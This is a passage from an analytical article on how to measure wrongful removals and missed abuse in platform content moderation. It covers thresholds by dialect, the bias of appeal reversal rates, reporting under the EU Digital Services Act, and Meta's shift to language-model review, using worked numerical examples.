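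Suppose β₀ is 60% for posts in standard English and 40% for posts in a minority dialect. The platform is then removing dialect posts on weaker evidence. In effect, it treats a miss as 0.67 times as bad as a wrongful removal in standard English, but 1.5 times as bad in the dialect. If the platform chose this difference to protect people attacked in the dialect, it should be able to explain that choice. If nobody chose the difference, the scores are probably too high for the dialect.

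Bakalar and colleagues would then look for the cause, such as too little training data, missing information about the post or a badly chosen prediction target. They advise against training the model to remove the gap, since this can hide the underlying problem.

The estimate needs far fewer labels than measuring recall does. With 500 labelled posts per group, spread evenly across the window, each β₀ has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and a gap between groups of more than about seven points is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate depends on accurate labels. Bakalar and colleagues have experts in the written policy relabel some of the posts, which helps with a dialect only if the experts understand it. The estimate also leaves out abuse that scores far below the threshold, so a platform still has to measure recall.

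### Why successful appeals are a poor guide

Platforms already count the removals they reverse on appeal, which makes reversals a tempting measure of wrongful removals. But a wrongful removal enters the count only if the author appeals and the second reviewer recognizes the mistake. If reviewers never restore a post that deserved removal,

reversed share of removals = (1 − precision) × share of wronged authors who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed.

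Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts in English and 1,000 in Amharic. English speakers are more likely to appeal a wrongful removal, and the reviewers understand English better. One in ten people whose posts were correctly removed also appeal, without success.

| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 300 |
| Wronged authors who appeal | 50 | 30 |
| Successful appeals | 40 | 12 |
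| Reversed share of removals | 4% | 1.2% |
| Reversed share of appeals | 29% | 12% |
| Precision | 90% | 70% |

Amharic speakers had three times as many acceptable posts removed, but both reversal rates make it look as if the platform treats them better. The platform would have to re-review random samples of unappealed removals and rejected appeals to find the problem.

The appeal rates in this example are invented, and there seem to be no public figures on how often members of different ethnic, religious or dialect groups appeal. Individual cases show that a failed appeal doesn't prove that a decision was right. Constantin describes how hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but got the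 accounts back only after the *New York Times* intervened. Errors like this may never be counted as reversals when the user has no journalist to help.

Appeals are more useful as a minimum. If a platform reverses R removals because they were wrong, it made at least R wrongful removals, whoever chose to appeal. Some reversals have other causes, such as new evidence or a gesture of goodwill. With ε as their share, Agarwal and colleagues write

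wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × R.

In their example, a platform removes a million posts, aims for an error rate of no more than 3%, and reverses 47,000 removals. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals had causes other than error. The platform doesn't have to wait for every appeal to see this, because the first 64% or so of those reversals already amount to 3% of removals. User reports give a similar minimum for missed abuse, since a report that leads the platform to remove a post usually reveals a miss.

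These minimums can't be used to rank groups. In the English and Amharic example, knowing that the platform made at least 40 mistakes in English and at least 12 in Amharic doesn't show which group it wronged more often. A low count also doesn't show that the platform made few mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues note that the second review shares the platform's policy, training and tools, so reviewers may repeat the first error.

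Agarwal and colleagues reject estimating the total number of mistakes from the overlap between those found by an audit and those found through appeals, because obvious mistakes are more likely to turn up in both. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from how many animals they catch twice. Suppose that 100 removals are wrong, half of them obviously. If an audit and the appeals process each find 80% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the others, they find 45 each, with 32.5 in common on average. The usual formula then gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 mistakes instead of 100.

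### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must also break these indicators down by official EU language. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), very large platforms must report at least twice a year and others at least once. The first reports to use a common template covered the second half of 2025 and were due in late February 2026.

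The template hasn't made the reports reliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports from eight very large platforms. The platforms followed the rules to varying degrees, and all eight had problems with data quality, including timeliness and completeness. Some submitted conflicting information to the EU's two reporting systems. YouTube reported an implausible 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people.

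The law also doesn't define "accuracy". According to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act Truly a Transparency Machine*, TikTok defined its error rate as the share of videos and ads it reinstated after an appeal, and counted the rest as accurate. In the English and Amharic example, this definition would give 96% accuracy for English and 98.8% for Amharic. X reported how often it overturned suspensions of all kinds, which may reveal little about its automated systems.

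The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that in 2019, before the DSA existed, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that the company publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. The group also wanted Facebook to publish reversal rates, but warned against using them as the only measure of accuracy. Facebook did not commit to the recommendations, arguing that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally.

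Agarwal and colleagues add that the DSA doesn't require a platform to declare a target in advance, so there may be no target to compare its records with. If the platform calculates accuracy from reversals, checking that figure against the reversals is circular. They also want each reversal matched to the period of the original removal. Otherwise, if a platform halves its removals in July, successful appeals against earlier removals can make the second half of the year look worse than it was.

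The breakdown by language misses many of the groups most at risk. It doesn't have to cover Arabic or Turkish, which are not official EU languages, and a figure for English combines all its dialects. INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, criticises the lack of figures on illegal hate speech by protected characteristic and the lack of clear moderation outcomes by country or language.

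The EU also runs a public database in which platforms record individual moderation decisions. *Trading nuance for scale* analysed 439 million of these records and found that one of their main limitations is the lack of language-specific data. The records don't identify the posts, so researchers can't judge the posts again. Researchers also can't use the records to measure recall, because they leave out posts on which the platform took no action.

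### Meta's newer systems and the dispute over them

Meta has been replacing human reviewers with language models. Wallace, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that by June 2026 models handled about half of review requests, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

On November 25, 2026, the *Guardian* published complaints from employees who objected to this change. Dupré reports that, besides the errors outside English, they described "skeleton teams", some with only half their former staff. Meta replied that the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It had already given both figures in July, so the tests may not have been very recent.

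If "mistakes" means wrongful removals and both figures come from the same posts, the systems are better on average, because moving a threshold can't reduce both wrongful removals and missed abuse. If "mistakes" also includes missed abuse, authors could be worse off. Suppose there are 1,200 abusive posts. Human reviewers miss 200 of them and remove 300 acceptable posts, making 500 mistakes. A new system misses 100 and removes 335 acceptable posts, making 435 mistakes. The new system makes 13% fewer mistakes and removes 10% more abusive posts, but it also makes 12% more wrongful removals.

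The improvement also seems to vary widely by type of violation. Meta (2026) reported in March that, in early tests, its systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Gains might vary as much between languages. Meta said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but this doesn't show how well they moderate each language. It also promised to deploy them only once they consistently outperformed its current methods. Outsiders can't check whether it kept that promise in every language without figures for each one.

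The autumn's election disputes are weaker evidence about these systems than they may appear. During protests on October 17, Meta suspended the No Kings coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes. According to Wallace, Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, then said its network security systems had detected a tool based on the AI model Claude. A rule against bursts of activity could affect groups that organise events more than others. But neither explanation involves a language model misreading a post, the kind of error the 13% figure probably covers.

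In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It also complained that automatic translation had changed a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" to "future president". Meta blamed technical errors and denied unequal treatment. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined Meta's explanation. That pattern deserves investigation, but a technical fault can also affect one side more than the other. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too.

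The Oversight Board (2026) attributed the restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts to overenforcement of Meta's fraud rules. It said Meta cites broad activity counts, such as accounts removed, but has no public metrics for how well its enforcement works or where it fails.

Different figures would be needed to settle each part of the dispute.

| Question | Figures needed |
|---|---|
| Do the new systems remove fewer acceptable posts? | False positive rates for human reviewers and the new systems on the same posts, by language and dialect |
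| Do they protect people better? | Recall by target group, using a sample that includes posts neither humans nor AI flagged |
| Are mistakes harder to fix? | The share of wrongful removals that Meta reverses in each language, and how long this takes, before and after the change |
| Did Meta treat one Brazilian campaign worse? | Each campaign's activity, the restrictions on its accounts, how many were wrongful and how long they lasted |

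For the first two comparisons, fluent speakers should label the posts without knowing what the human reviewers or the AI decided. If humans wrongly remove 5% of the acceptable posts they review, confirming a 13% improvement in a single language could take about 16,500 acceptable posts, but about 430 would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. Meta could check all 24 official EU languages for an increase that large with about 10,000 acceptable posts.
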